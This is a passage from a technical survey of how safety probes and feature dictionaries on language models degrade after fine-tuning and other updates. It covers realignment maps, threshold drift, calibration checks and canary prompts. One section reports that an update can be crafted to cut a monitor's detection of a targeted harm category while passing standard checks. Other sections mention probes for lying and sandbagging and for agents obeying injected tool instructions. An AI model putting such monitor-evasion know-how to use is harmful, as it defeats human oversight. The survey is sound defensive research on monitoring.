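The monitored property explains some of the disagreement. Duan's refusal probes also used XSTest, and they were the ones that hardly changed, so the studies roughly agree on the prompts they share. But the same prompts can also give probes that degrade. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm trained probes on XSTest, then fine-tuned 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 on just 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The average AUROC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10.

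Layer choice probably explains little. Tsatsos also tested a simpler probe at every layer of every network, and the worst loss anywhere was 0.030.

Prompt format is a better candidate. At the last token of a chat template, the model is about to answer, and fine-tuning on answers might well change activations more there than in the middle of raw text. Duan's small check of 12 cells is consistent with this idea but doesn't establish it. Probes reading the model's response lost 0.082, while those reading the prompt lost 0.030.

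The harm to probes also depends on the kind of update, and the amount of training is a poor guide to it. Training on 800,000 examples harmed Tsatsos's probes less than training on 256 harmed Bakker and Louizos's. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that reinforcement learning alone barely changed the models' activations, which kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the originals, so the probes were unaffected. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, summarise another team's work that followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

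The starting model may matter as much as the update. Instruction tuning teaches a base model to distinguish requests it should refuse, which can compensate for a rotation. Duan's models had already been instruction-tuned, and the refusal probes started at a median AUROC of 0.99, which left almost no room for improvement. I think the starting model and the prompt format are the most likely explanations, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

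### Probes on a model still in training

Representations change much faster while a model is still learning. Dingeto fitted probes to small models partway through training, then continued training the models. Within 1,500 more steps, the probes' performance had fallen to near chance in all three runs. Probes fitted to one model also failed on another that differed only in its random seed, in all six pairs tested.

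Here too the signal had moved. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels on about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the probes' performance in all nine cases. The models that Dingeto trained had at most 160 million parameters, and their representations may well be less settled than those of a finished commercial model, so the figure of 1,500 steps does not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. Still, anyone using a probe to monitor a training run would need to refit or realign it regularly.

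### Realigning a frozen probe

Realignment leaves the probe as it is and translates the updated model's activations back into the old model's coordinates. It takes four steps.

1. Collect prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$. They need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through the old and the updated model, and record the pair $\varphi(x_i)$ and $\varphi'(x_i)$ at the probe's layer.
3. Find the matrix $A$ and shift $c$ that bring the new activations as close as possible to the old ones:

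$$\min_{A,\,c}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|A\,\varphi'(x_i)+c-\varphi(x_i)\big\|^2+\lambda\,\|A\|^2$$

4. Score new traffic with the old probe on the translated activation, $w\cdot\big(A\,\varphi'(x)+c\big)+b$.

The sum is ordinary least squares. The term with $\lambda$, a ridge penalty, discourages large entries in $A$. A constraint of this kind is necessary because, when activations have length 4,096, $A$ has nearly 17 million entries, and a few hundred prompts cannot determine them all.

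A stricter constraint limits the map $A$ to rotations and reflections. The best such map has an exact solution, called the Procrustes solution, which *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) uses to compare an original network with a modified one. Summing the products of paired activations gives a matrix $K=\sum_i\varphi(x_i)\,\varphi'(x_i)^{\top}$, and its singular value decomposition $K=USV^{\top}$ gives $A=UV^{\top}$.

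We can add a second prompt to the earlier example of a quarter turn, where the probe is $w=(1,0)$. The old activations $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$ score 3 and 1, and the new ones, $(-1,3)$ and $(-2,1)$, score −1 and −2. Fitting the new activations to the old ones by least squares, without a penalty or shift, recovers the map that sends $(p,q)$ to $(q,-p)$. This map takes the new activations back to $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, so the scores are 3 and 1 again. The fit doesn't require knowing the rotation in advance or which prompt was harmful.

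Rearranging the score gives $(A^{\top}w)\cdot\varphi'(x)+(w\cdot c+b)$, which is a linear probe with a new direction and a new offset, so the operator does not need to apply a large matrix to every token afterwards. In the example, the new direction is $(0,1)$.

With a ridge penalty, $A^{\top}w$ is also exactly the direction that a new linear regression on the updated model would learn if trained to reproduce the old probe's scores. This form of realignment therefore trains a new probe on labels from the old model and the old probe, so it needs no human labelling, but the new probe inherits the old one's mistakes.

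Duan tested realignment on 216 cells from three of the updates. In 105 cells the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all of the other 111: 51 for personal data, 27 for harmful requests, 24 for high-stakes situations and 9 for refusal. Duan fitted the map on one set of prompts and tested it on a separate set. When Duan substituted a random rotation, or shuffled the pairs so that old and new activations came from different prompts, the probes did far worse than with no realignment.

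A cell passed if realignment recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This standard was generous, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would meet the second condition without any repair. The AUROCs are stronger evidence than the number of cells that passed. Realigned privacy probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

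Realignment has had mixed results elsewhere. In the study of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 that Shire and Kim summarise, it closed much of the gap between the frozen probe and a refitted one, but sometimes levelled off below the refitted probe and sometimes did worse than the frozen one. Rotation alone may also be too restrictive. In Dingeto's small models, it recovered only about half of the probes' lost performance, and nearly full recovery also required a non-rotational change in about 16 to 64 dimensions.

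### Probes built on distances to anchor prompts

Bakker and Louizos try to make a probe portable from the start, by describing an activation through its relations to other activations. They choose a fixed set of anchor prompts $a_1,\dots,a_k$, often 300 of them, and replace each activation $g(x)$ with its angles to the anchors:

$$r(x)=\big[\,s(g(x),g(a_1)),\ \dots,\ s(g(x),g(a_k))\,\big],\qquad s(u,v)=\arccos\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

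The probe then takes $k$ angles as input, however wide the model is. In the global version, $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one vector, so nobody has to match one model's layers to another's. Rotating the prompt and the anchors together doesn't change the angles between them.

Fine-tuning degraded global anchored probes less than ordinary probes in the XSTest experiment described above. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the anchored probes' average AUROC fell by 0.001 to 0.012, while that of ordinary probes fell by 0.048 to 0.081. On the smaller model, anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042 and ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098. Anchored probes that used a single layer were less dependable, and on the larger model they did worse than ordinary probes after every fine-tune.

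The argument about rotation cannot explain this success. The probes compared the updated model's activations with anchor activations saved from the original model, so a shared rotation would have changed the angles between them. When Bakker and Louizos also ran the anchors through the updated model, as the argument implies they should, the global probes generally did no better and in several cases did worse. A simpler explanation is that the global probe pooled six layers, so a shift at one layer could do less damage, while the figures for ordinary probes are averages over six separate single-layer probes. An ordinary probe trained on all six layers at once would be a fairer comparison.

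The case for anchors is stronger when the successor is an entirely different model. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same length, so a probe trained on one can be applied directly to the other, but in tests on trivia questions it performed at chance. Anchored probes transferred well between the same two models. Across trivia, safety and mathematics tasks, with a procedure to choose the best source model, transferred probes kept on average at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the target model. For example, if the target's own probe scored 0.90, keeping 85% of its margin over the chance score of 0.50 would give 0.84.

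Some transferred probes failed completely, which you can't see from the average. One probe, meant to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would be correct, scored 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance. A probe trained on that model scored 0.79, so the information was there, but you could only tell that the transferred probe missed it by using labelled examples from GPT-OSS.

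### Maps between different models

Realignment also works between different models, if the map can convert activations of one length to another. Alpman and Altun (2026) tested this in *Train Once, Transfer Where?* on all 30 ordered pairs of six models from four families. They fitted a rotation to 600 unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset and used it to transfer probes between models. On three tasks (ranking responses by preference, recognising unsafe prompts and judging the difficulty of maths problems), the best transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe trained on the target model. Rotations also beat global anchored probes by 0.11 or 0.19 AUROC, depending on the type of probe, while using only one layer where the anchored probes used all of them.

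The type of probe affected how well it transferred to other models, because logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, can put heavy weight on directions in which activations vary little if those directions happen to separate the training prompts. A simpler kind, the mean-difference probe, points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. The simpler probes transferred as well or better on all four of the main tasks. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether statements are true, moving a probe all the way to the mean difference lowered its AUROC on its own model from 0.93 to 0.87 but raised it on other models from 0.81 to 0.82. A developer who tunes a probe to be as accurate as possible on the current model may therefore make it transfer less well to others.

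More surprisingly, ridge regression and neural networks matched the target's activations more closely than rotations did on the sentences used for fitting, yet the probes they carried did worse. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) give a likely reason in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. Along each principal direction of the prompts used for fitting, a ridge map keeps a share $v/(v+\lambda)$ of the activation, where $v$ is the sum of the prompts' squared deviations from their mean along that direction and $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. The map keeps 90% when $v$ is nine times $\lambda$, but it keeps nothing when the prompts do not vary along that direction, so any part of a probe that depends on it is lost.

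Armstrong and colleagues turn this into a coverage score. For a tool $\delta$, such as the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and a matrix $X$ whose rows are the centred activations used to fit the map, the score is

$$c=\frac{\|\delta\,(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}X\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

The value of $c$ ranges from 0 to 1, and computing it requires no labels from the target model. If the two models are linearly related on the given prompts, the expected carried tool provably approaches the target's own as $c$ approaches 1.

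Their experiments covered 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, in 110 ordered pairs. One tool was a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations. The team measured recovery, which is the effect of a carried direction divided by the effect of the target's own direction. A map fitted to 5,400 ordinary questions gave an average recovery of 54%. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, with no labels from the target, raised it to 102%, while random directions recovered about 1% or less. For refusal, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8.

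Coverage is easy to misjudge by eye. Another tool picked the correct answer to multiple-choice science questions. The map was fitted on ordinary questions that included 600 from the same dataset, but recovery was only 16%. The tool's input is a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map had been fitted on questions alone. Adding prompts with candidate answers raised recovery to 88%.

This also helps explain why studies disagree about rotations. Alpman and Altun fitted their maps to neutral sentences, which cover few of the directions a safety probe needs. A ridge map shrinks the poorly covered directions, while a rotation preserves lengths within the space that the sentences span. Armstrong and colleagues added relevant prompts, and ridge maps then worked. Dingeto had thousands of pairs for very small models, enough to fit the stretching that a rotation cannot represent. A rotation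 therefore looks like the safer choice when prompts are few or irrelevant, and a general linear map when they are plentiful and relevant. None of these studies varied both the map and the prompts widely enough to settle this.

### What realignment needs and what it cannot restore

Fitting a map between the old and updated models requires activations from both on the same prompts, so the operator must be able to run the old model or must have saved its activations on a known set of prompts. For linear probes and a ridge map, the operator can save just the prompts and every probe's score on each prompt, because fitting the map comes down to reproducing those scores. The operator also needs access to the updated model's activations, which an outside auditor with only a chat interface lacks.

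If the original labelled prompts still exist, retraining the probe is usually better than realigning it. Whether a prompt is harmful does not depend on which model receives it, so the old labels remain valid, and running the prompts through the updated model takes about as much work as collecting pairs for a map. Duan recommends trying realignment first and retraining only if that fails. Alpman and Altun prefer retraining when the texts are available, and reserve transfer for texts that have been deleted, cannot be shared under privacy rules, or belong to another company. Alpman and Altun's order seems right to me, because in their tests a transferred probe was only about as good as one trained on labelled examples from the target model, using at most 4 examples for unsafe prompts and 57 for difficult maths problems.

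Some labels change with the model. Alpman and Altun tested probes for sycophancy, which they defined as a model switching its answer to match the user's stated bias. Logistic probes scored 0.82 on the models they were trained on and 0.62 after transfer, partly because the models were sycophantic on different prompts. A probe that matched the old model's behaviour was therefore wrong about the new one. Any probe for lying or deliberate underperformance would have the same problem after an update that changed when the model does these things.

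A map cannot recover a signal that the updated model has stopped encoding, as in Dingeto's story models. It also cannot correct the old probe's mistakes. If the probe wrongly flagged "How do I kill a Python process?" before the update, it will flag it again after a perfect realignment. And a map fitted to ordinary prompts carries no information about activations that occur only on unusual prompts, such as ones containing a backdoor's trigger phrase.

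A close match between the translated and old activations therefore doesn't prove that the probe has been repaired, and Alpman and Altun's results show that it can even be misleading. The operator still has to test the realigned probe on labelled prompts at the threshold in use, because Shire and Kim found that realignment can preserve the AUROC but leave the false-alarm rate far from its target.

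## When alarm thresholds shift and accuracy scores do not

Most results on probes and model updates are reported as AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm. After an update, a probe may rank harmful prompts above benign ones as well as before but raise several times as many false alarms, or miss half the harmful prompts it used to catch.

Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with a mean of 0 for benign prompts and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what the same threshold flags if an update applies the same formula to every score $s$.

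| Score after the update | Benign prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ (no change) | 1.0% | 75% | 0.98 |
| $s + 0.5$ | 3.4% | 88% | 0.98 |
| $1.2s + 0.5$ | 6.4% | 93% | 0.98 |
| $s - 0.5$ | 0.2% | 57% | 0.98 |

None of these formulas changes the order of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same. Shire and Kim say that a monitor fails closed if an update at least doubles the share of benign prompts it flags, and fails open if the update cuts that share by at least half. Adding 0.5 to every score makes this monitor fail closed, and subtracting 0.5 makes it fail open.

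Failing closed annoys users and costs money. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) reports that linear probes work well as a low-compute first stage for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. If a classifier that uses more compute then checks every prompt the probe flags, a rise in the probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 6.4% on a million benign prompts a day means 64,000 extra checks instead of 10,000. Failing open is harder to notice because alarms become rarer, which looks like good news, and people whose harmful requests get through have no reason to complain.

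The stricter the threshold, the more a shift in scores multiplies the false-alarm rate. Adding 0.5 to every score would have multiplied a target rate of 5% by 2.5, a target of 1% by 3.4, and a target of 0.1% by 4.8. AUROC depends little on the top 1% of benign scores, because very few of the pairs it compares include them.

A high AUROC is weak evidence that a monitor's alarms will work, even if the model never changes. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B will carry out planted instructions it has just read in a tool result. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%. Two monitors with thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases.

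A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per attempt or per task. If each of ten independent attempts at a harmless task has a 5% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40%. An operator who wants to know what an update did therefore needs the monitor's actual false-alarm rate from before the update, measured per task if people review alarms per task.

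### Fixed thresholds after public updates

Shire and Kim trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts on open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to a later public version of the model. Their main results cover 16 updates, two of which they tested on two datasets, making 18 combinations of update and dataset.

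In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and most turned it into an instruction-tuned one. The monitor failed closed in eight of the nine cells. In the second phase, all but one of the updates started from a model that was already instruction-tuned. Two of those nine monitors failed closed and one failed open. The table shows selected results from both phases.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
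|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Llama-3-8B base to Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tune | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
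| Tulu-3-8B, preference-tuned to final | 0.91 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The share of benign prompts flagged rose most on Mistral-7B, from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is higher than the ratio of those two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random divisions of the benign prompts.) That cell's AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any cell. Under Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or ends below 0.70, so an operator using them would have passed all 18.

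The probe also caught more harmful prompts in all ten cells that failed closed, as it does in the worked example when every score rises. After the Mistral update that failed open, the probe caught half as many harmful prompts as before.

Close similarity between the old and new activations doesn't rule out a failure either. Shire and Kim compared them using centred kernel alignment, a measure on which 1 means two sets of activations are identical up to rotation and scale. The two Llama base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-alarm rate roughly tripled. The alarm rate depends on movement along the probe's direction, while the measure covers movement in every direction.

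A threshold can also work for one kind of benign prompt and fail for another. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the false-alarm rate rose by only 17% on prompts like those used to set the threshold, while it more than doubled on XSTest prompts that sound alarming but are safe. Tsatsos's probes, whose AUROC barely changed on successor models, flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

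### Which updates move the threshold

The two phases of Shire and Kim's study differed in more than the type of update, so their results cannot establish that instruction tuning a base model disturbs thresholds while later updates mostly leave them alone. They fed every model raw text in the first phase but gave the instruction-tuned models their usual chat templates in the second. They also chose the second phase's updates by a rule written in advance, but selected the first phase's without a written rule.

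The position where the probe reads activations also matters. In the second phase's main results, the probe averaged activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used the last position of the chat template, three monitors failed open and none failed closed. The ratio for the update from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from above 1 (2.25) to below 1 (0.495). The researchers also reselected the probe's layer for this test, so the position may not be the whole cause. Either way, an operator couldn't use one probe's result to predict which way another would fail on the same update.

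Other work also suggests that thresholds shift more when an update starts from a base model. Shire and Kim summarise *The Base Case*, an anonymous paper made public in October 2026, which moved probes between the training stages of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate. The probes' rankings held up but the thresholds drifted, and they drifted less when the update started from an already post-trained model. Shire and Kim's own second phase fits this pattern. The largest rise in the false-alarm rate came from the only update to a base model, OLMo-2, while four later training steps on OLMo-2 and Tulu-3 left the rate between 0.78 and 1.06 times its old value. However, the base-model update also switched from raw text to a chat template, which may explain some of the rise.

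The choice of training data has a clearer effect. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral-7B base model separately on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target for the general data and 21 times for the safety data. The errors were largest at 25 steps and smaller at 100 and 400.

The movement of benign prompts' activations suggests why. With each activation entry measured in standard deviations, the average benign prompt moved 29 under the general data and 51 under the safety data, almost entirely at right angles to the probe. The cosine of the angle with the probe's direction was −0.0013 for the general data and 0.041 for the safety data, so the movement along the probe (distance times cosine) was about −0.04 and 2.1 respectively. Shire and Kim read this as safety training pushing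 benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side, though they ran each fine-tune only once. The result is also a reason for caution about Duan's finding that refusal probes kept their AUROC after safety fine-tuning, because their thresholds could still have drifted.

Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can have a similar effect. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that frozen probes kept an AUROC of 0.750 to 0.995, but the probes' accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or less in 49 of 72 cells.

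### A model with two numbers

The updates in Shire and Kim's study did not erase the signal. Refitting a probe on the updated model typically changed its AUROC by less than 0.01. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that fresh probes for truthfulness made fewer errors on post-trained versions of OLMo-3 than on its base model, however many labels they trained on.

What changed was mostly the mean and the spread of the benign scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model takes the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of the scores before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, and moves each old score $x$ to

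$$\tilde{x} = \mu_1 + (x-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

The model then counts how many of the moved scores reach the old threshold. In the worked example, with $\mu_1 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_1 = 1.2$, an old score of 2 moves to 2.9 and now sets off an alarm. The model doesn't assume a normal distribution, because it shifts and stretches the old scores without changing the shape of their distribution.

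Shire and Kim registered a test of the model before they had any scores from the second phase. In 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, the modelled change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. That figure overstates the model's accuracy because many of the rates had barely changed. Among the 22 that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was within that factor in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that shifted the mean but not the spread. A correction that only recentres the scores would therefore often be insufficient.

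The model can explain a change after an update, but an operator cannot use it to predict one, because it takes the new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-alarm rate it then reproduces.

### Estimating the false-alarm rate from stored prompts

The same two numbers do give a practical check after an update. The operator keeps the benign prompts that set the original threshold $T$, runs them through the updated model, and computes the new mean and standard deviation. If $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$, the estimated change in the false-alarm rate is

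$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}$$

The check raises a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, the numerator is 6.4% and the denominator is 1%, so $G$ is 6.4. The calculation doesn't require harmful prompts or new labels.

Shire and Kim compared this estimated-rate check with three alternatives on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase. The AUROC rule applies Duan's criteria to labelled prompts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores. The third alternative counts how many stored prompts reach the threshold before and after the update. Shire and Kim called a combination damaged if the false-alarm rate on separate benign prompts had at least doubled or fallen by at least half. About 103 combinations were damaged.

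| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Estimated rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught slightly more damage than the estimated rate did, but it also raised a warning in almost half the harmless cases, because it responds to a change anywhere in the distribution. If an update rearranges scores between −1 and 1 but leaves the top 1% unchanged, the test may well raise a warning even though no additional benign prompts cross the threshold.

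The direct count did about as well as the estimate and is simpler, but it is subject to sampling noise because only about ten of 1,000 stored prompts lie above a 1% threshold. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, and it identified damaged cases better than the count did when only 200 prompts were available, but it assumes the scores have normal tails. When Shire and Kim shifted all scores up or down by fixed amounts, the check still flagged 95% of the damaged cases but cleared only 57% of the undamaged ones. An operator with thousands of stored prompts could reasonably use the direct count.

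### Re-setting the threshold

If the rate has changed, the simplest repair is to keep the same probe and choose a new threshold. The operator scores stored benign prompts with the updated model and picks the value that only 1% of the scores reach. If an update turns every score $s$ into $1.2s + 0.5$, the new threshold is 3.30, and the probe again flags 1% of benign prompts and 75% of harmful ones.

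Shire and Kim re-set the threshold in all nine cells of the first phase, using 1,000 benign prompts each time. This brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. On Mistral-7B, the re-set threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, somewhat less than the 40% caught before the update. The frozen threshold had caught 79% after the update, but with a 15% false-alarm rate. In the cells for other models, detection ended up close to its earlier level or above it.

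Those false-alarm rates are averages over many random splits of the prompts, but an operator resets a threshold only once. With 1,000 prompts, the new threshold is near the tenth-highest score, and Shire and Kim put the standard deviation of the resulting rate at about 0.31 percentage points. A single reset meant to give a 1% rate could easily give 0.6% or 1.4%.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a planning rule for the number of benign samples. To estimate a false-alarm rate $p$ to within a relative error $r$, about 95% of the time, an operator needs roughly

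$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Estimating a 1% false-alarm rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 samples, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. Gao derives the minimum sample size for a different goal, setting a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below a target with a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, the minimum is 59 independent benign cases for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. One of Gao's benchmarks had only 23, too few to certify a threshold even for a 10% target.

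At each release, Berlin, who works on AI security at Cisco, recalibrates the full range of raw scores to a fixed scale on which 0.3 always corresponds to a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.5 to 0.1%. One team can then block at 0.5 and another can send alerts at 0.3 without changing their settings when the model changes. In a test on credit-card fraud, the false-alarm rates on held-out transactions were within 2.3% (relative) of their targets, for targets as low as 0.1%. The test used one classifier and no update, so it did not check stability across releases, which depends on repeating the calibration each time with enough fresh scores from suitable benign cases.

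Suitable benign prompts come from the population on which the operator set the threshold. In *The Base Case*, matching decisions on benign prompts from another population left the false-alarm rate off target. Live traffic is a risky substitute because its mix of requests can change along with the model. Shire and Kim tested a repair that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled traffic scores. It worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5% after the update, the repaired monitors caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. Contaminated reference prompts can also make the re-set fail, so the stored set needs protection comparable to what the model's weights get, with restricted write access and a recorded checksum.

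### Realignment and the threshold

A new threshold may still be necessary after realignment, although the old one would be right again if the translated activations matched the old activations exactly.

In practice, the match is not close enough. Shire and Kim fitted maps for the nine first-phase cells, the nine second-phase updates and nine fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. The false-alarm rate was off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a ridge map, and in 13 with a rotation. The realigned probes' AUROC was fine throughout, but so was the frozen probes', so there was no loss of ranking for realignment to repair.

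A small error in the map can cause this. If a map reproduced the average benign score perfectly but shrank the spread from 1 to 0.9, the share of benign prompts above 2.33 would fall from 1% to 0.5%. The few benign prompts near the threshold have little effect on either kind of map, because each is fitted to all the prompts at once. Shire and Kim predicted how much each map would shrink the scores, but their prediction failed, so the exact cause is still unknown.

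Duan reported that realignment repaired 111 degraded probes and that none of them needed further score calibration. But Duan judged the repairs by AUROC, which could not have revealed a wrong threshold. An operator may need to realign or retrain a probe that no longer ranks well before setting a new threshold, but can skip that step if the probe still ranks well.

### Why benign prompts are not enough

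The estimated rate, the direct count and the re-set use only benign scores. An update that lowered the scores of harmful prompts but left benign scores unchanged would pass both checks, and the re-set would leave the threshold where it was. Berlin also deliberately separates false alarms from detection. Calibration defines each score in terms of false alarms, and the operator must judge separately how much the detector catches at a given false-alarm rate.

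Duan's results show how much detection can still be lost when the alarm threshold is re-set exactly. Besides AUROC, Duan recorded the share of positive prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate. For probes that detect high-stakes situations, the median loss across all updates was 0.014 in AUROC but almost 12 percentage points in detection at that rate. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median losses were 0.024 in AUROC and 10 points in detection.

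Averages over all harmful prompts can also hide a monitor's failure to detect one kind. Suppose 5% of the harmful prompts in the worked example concern one topic, and an update lowers their mean score from 3 to 1. The monitor's detection rate on that topic falls from 75% to 9%, but the overall AUROC falls by only about 0.01 and the benign scores don't change.

Shire and Kim showed that someone who controls an update could deliberately cause this kind of loss. They targeted three categories of harmful prompt, with five training runs for each at the stronger of two settings. In one category, three of the five runs cut detection by at least 10 percentage points without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check.

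Shire and Kim's remedy was a set of canary prompts, which are labelled harmful prompts that the operator keeps secret and uses only for testing. After each update, the operator measures how many canaries in each category the monitor still catches at the threshold in use. Eight of the models altered at the stronger setting had lost at least 10 points of detection in the targeted category. With 47 to 99 canaries per category, the check flagged all eight, both at the old threshold and after the threshold was reset. It raised no false alarms on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had chosen its cutoff to guarantee that.

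The canary check was designed after the attack results were known, and it was not tested against an attacker who knew about it. Canaries also protect only the categories they cover, and sets this small give rough measurements. On 47 prompts, a measured detection rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so a set of that size can expose a collapse in one category but may miss a modest decline.

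## Feature dictionaries after fine-tuning and compression

A feature dictionary resembles thousands of probes, each with a built-in cutoff. Feature $j$ has strength $f_j=\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, where $w_j$ is the direction the encoder reads from the activation $x$, and $\sigma$ sets weak or negative values to zero. The decoder adds up the active features to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The usual measure of quality is the unexplained variance, the average of $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. It is 0 for perfect reconstruction.

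Suppose activations have three entries, and a dictionary with no offsets has two features. "French text" reads the first entry and "politeness" reads the second. Polite French text gives the activation $(3,1,0)$, so the features have strengths 3 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact. After an update to the model, the dictionary can go stale in three ways:

1. Reconstruction gets worse. If polite French text now gives $(-3,1,0)$, the encoder sets the negative value to zero and the decoder returns $(0,1,0)$.
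2. A feature fires on different inputs. If harmful requests used to give $(0,0,0)$ and now give $(0,3,0)$, the reconstruction is still exact, but the label "politeness" is wrong.
3. A new concept has no entry. If the model starts to use the third entry, neither feature responds to it.

A wrong label does not change reconstruction error, and a rare new concept barely raises it. Suppose the first entry of an activation vector is 3 on half of all tokens and 0 on the rest, the second is 1 on half and 0 on the rest, and the dictionary reconstructs both exactly. If the third entry, which the dictionary misses, is 2 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, the unexplained variance rises from 0 to only about 0.16%.

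### From base models to chat models

Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, so researchers often apply one trained on a base model to its chat version. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that this usually works and attributed this to the similarity between the two models' activations.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effect of the new inputs from the effect of the new weights. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on six base models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. Switching from web text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss came from input drift. The Qwen dictionaries hardly got worse, which the team attributes to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

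Transfer can still fail at particular layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked text over several passes. Dictionaries trained on the base model worked as well on the instruction-tuned version as dictionaries trained on that version, except at the deepest layer.

A measurement error can hide how poorly a feature dictionary transfers to a fine-tuned model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a base-model dictionary explained only 50% of the variance in the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from the wrong layer. Intervening on selected features still flipped the model's behaviour in all 30 test cases, so a dictionary that reconstructs badly overall can still contain some useful features.

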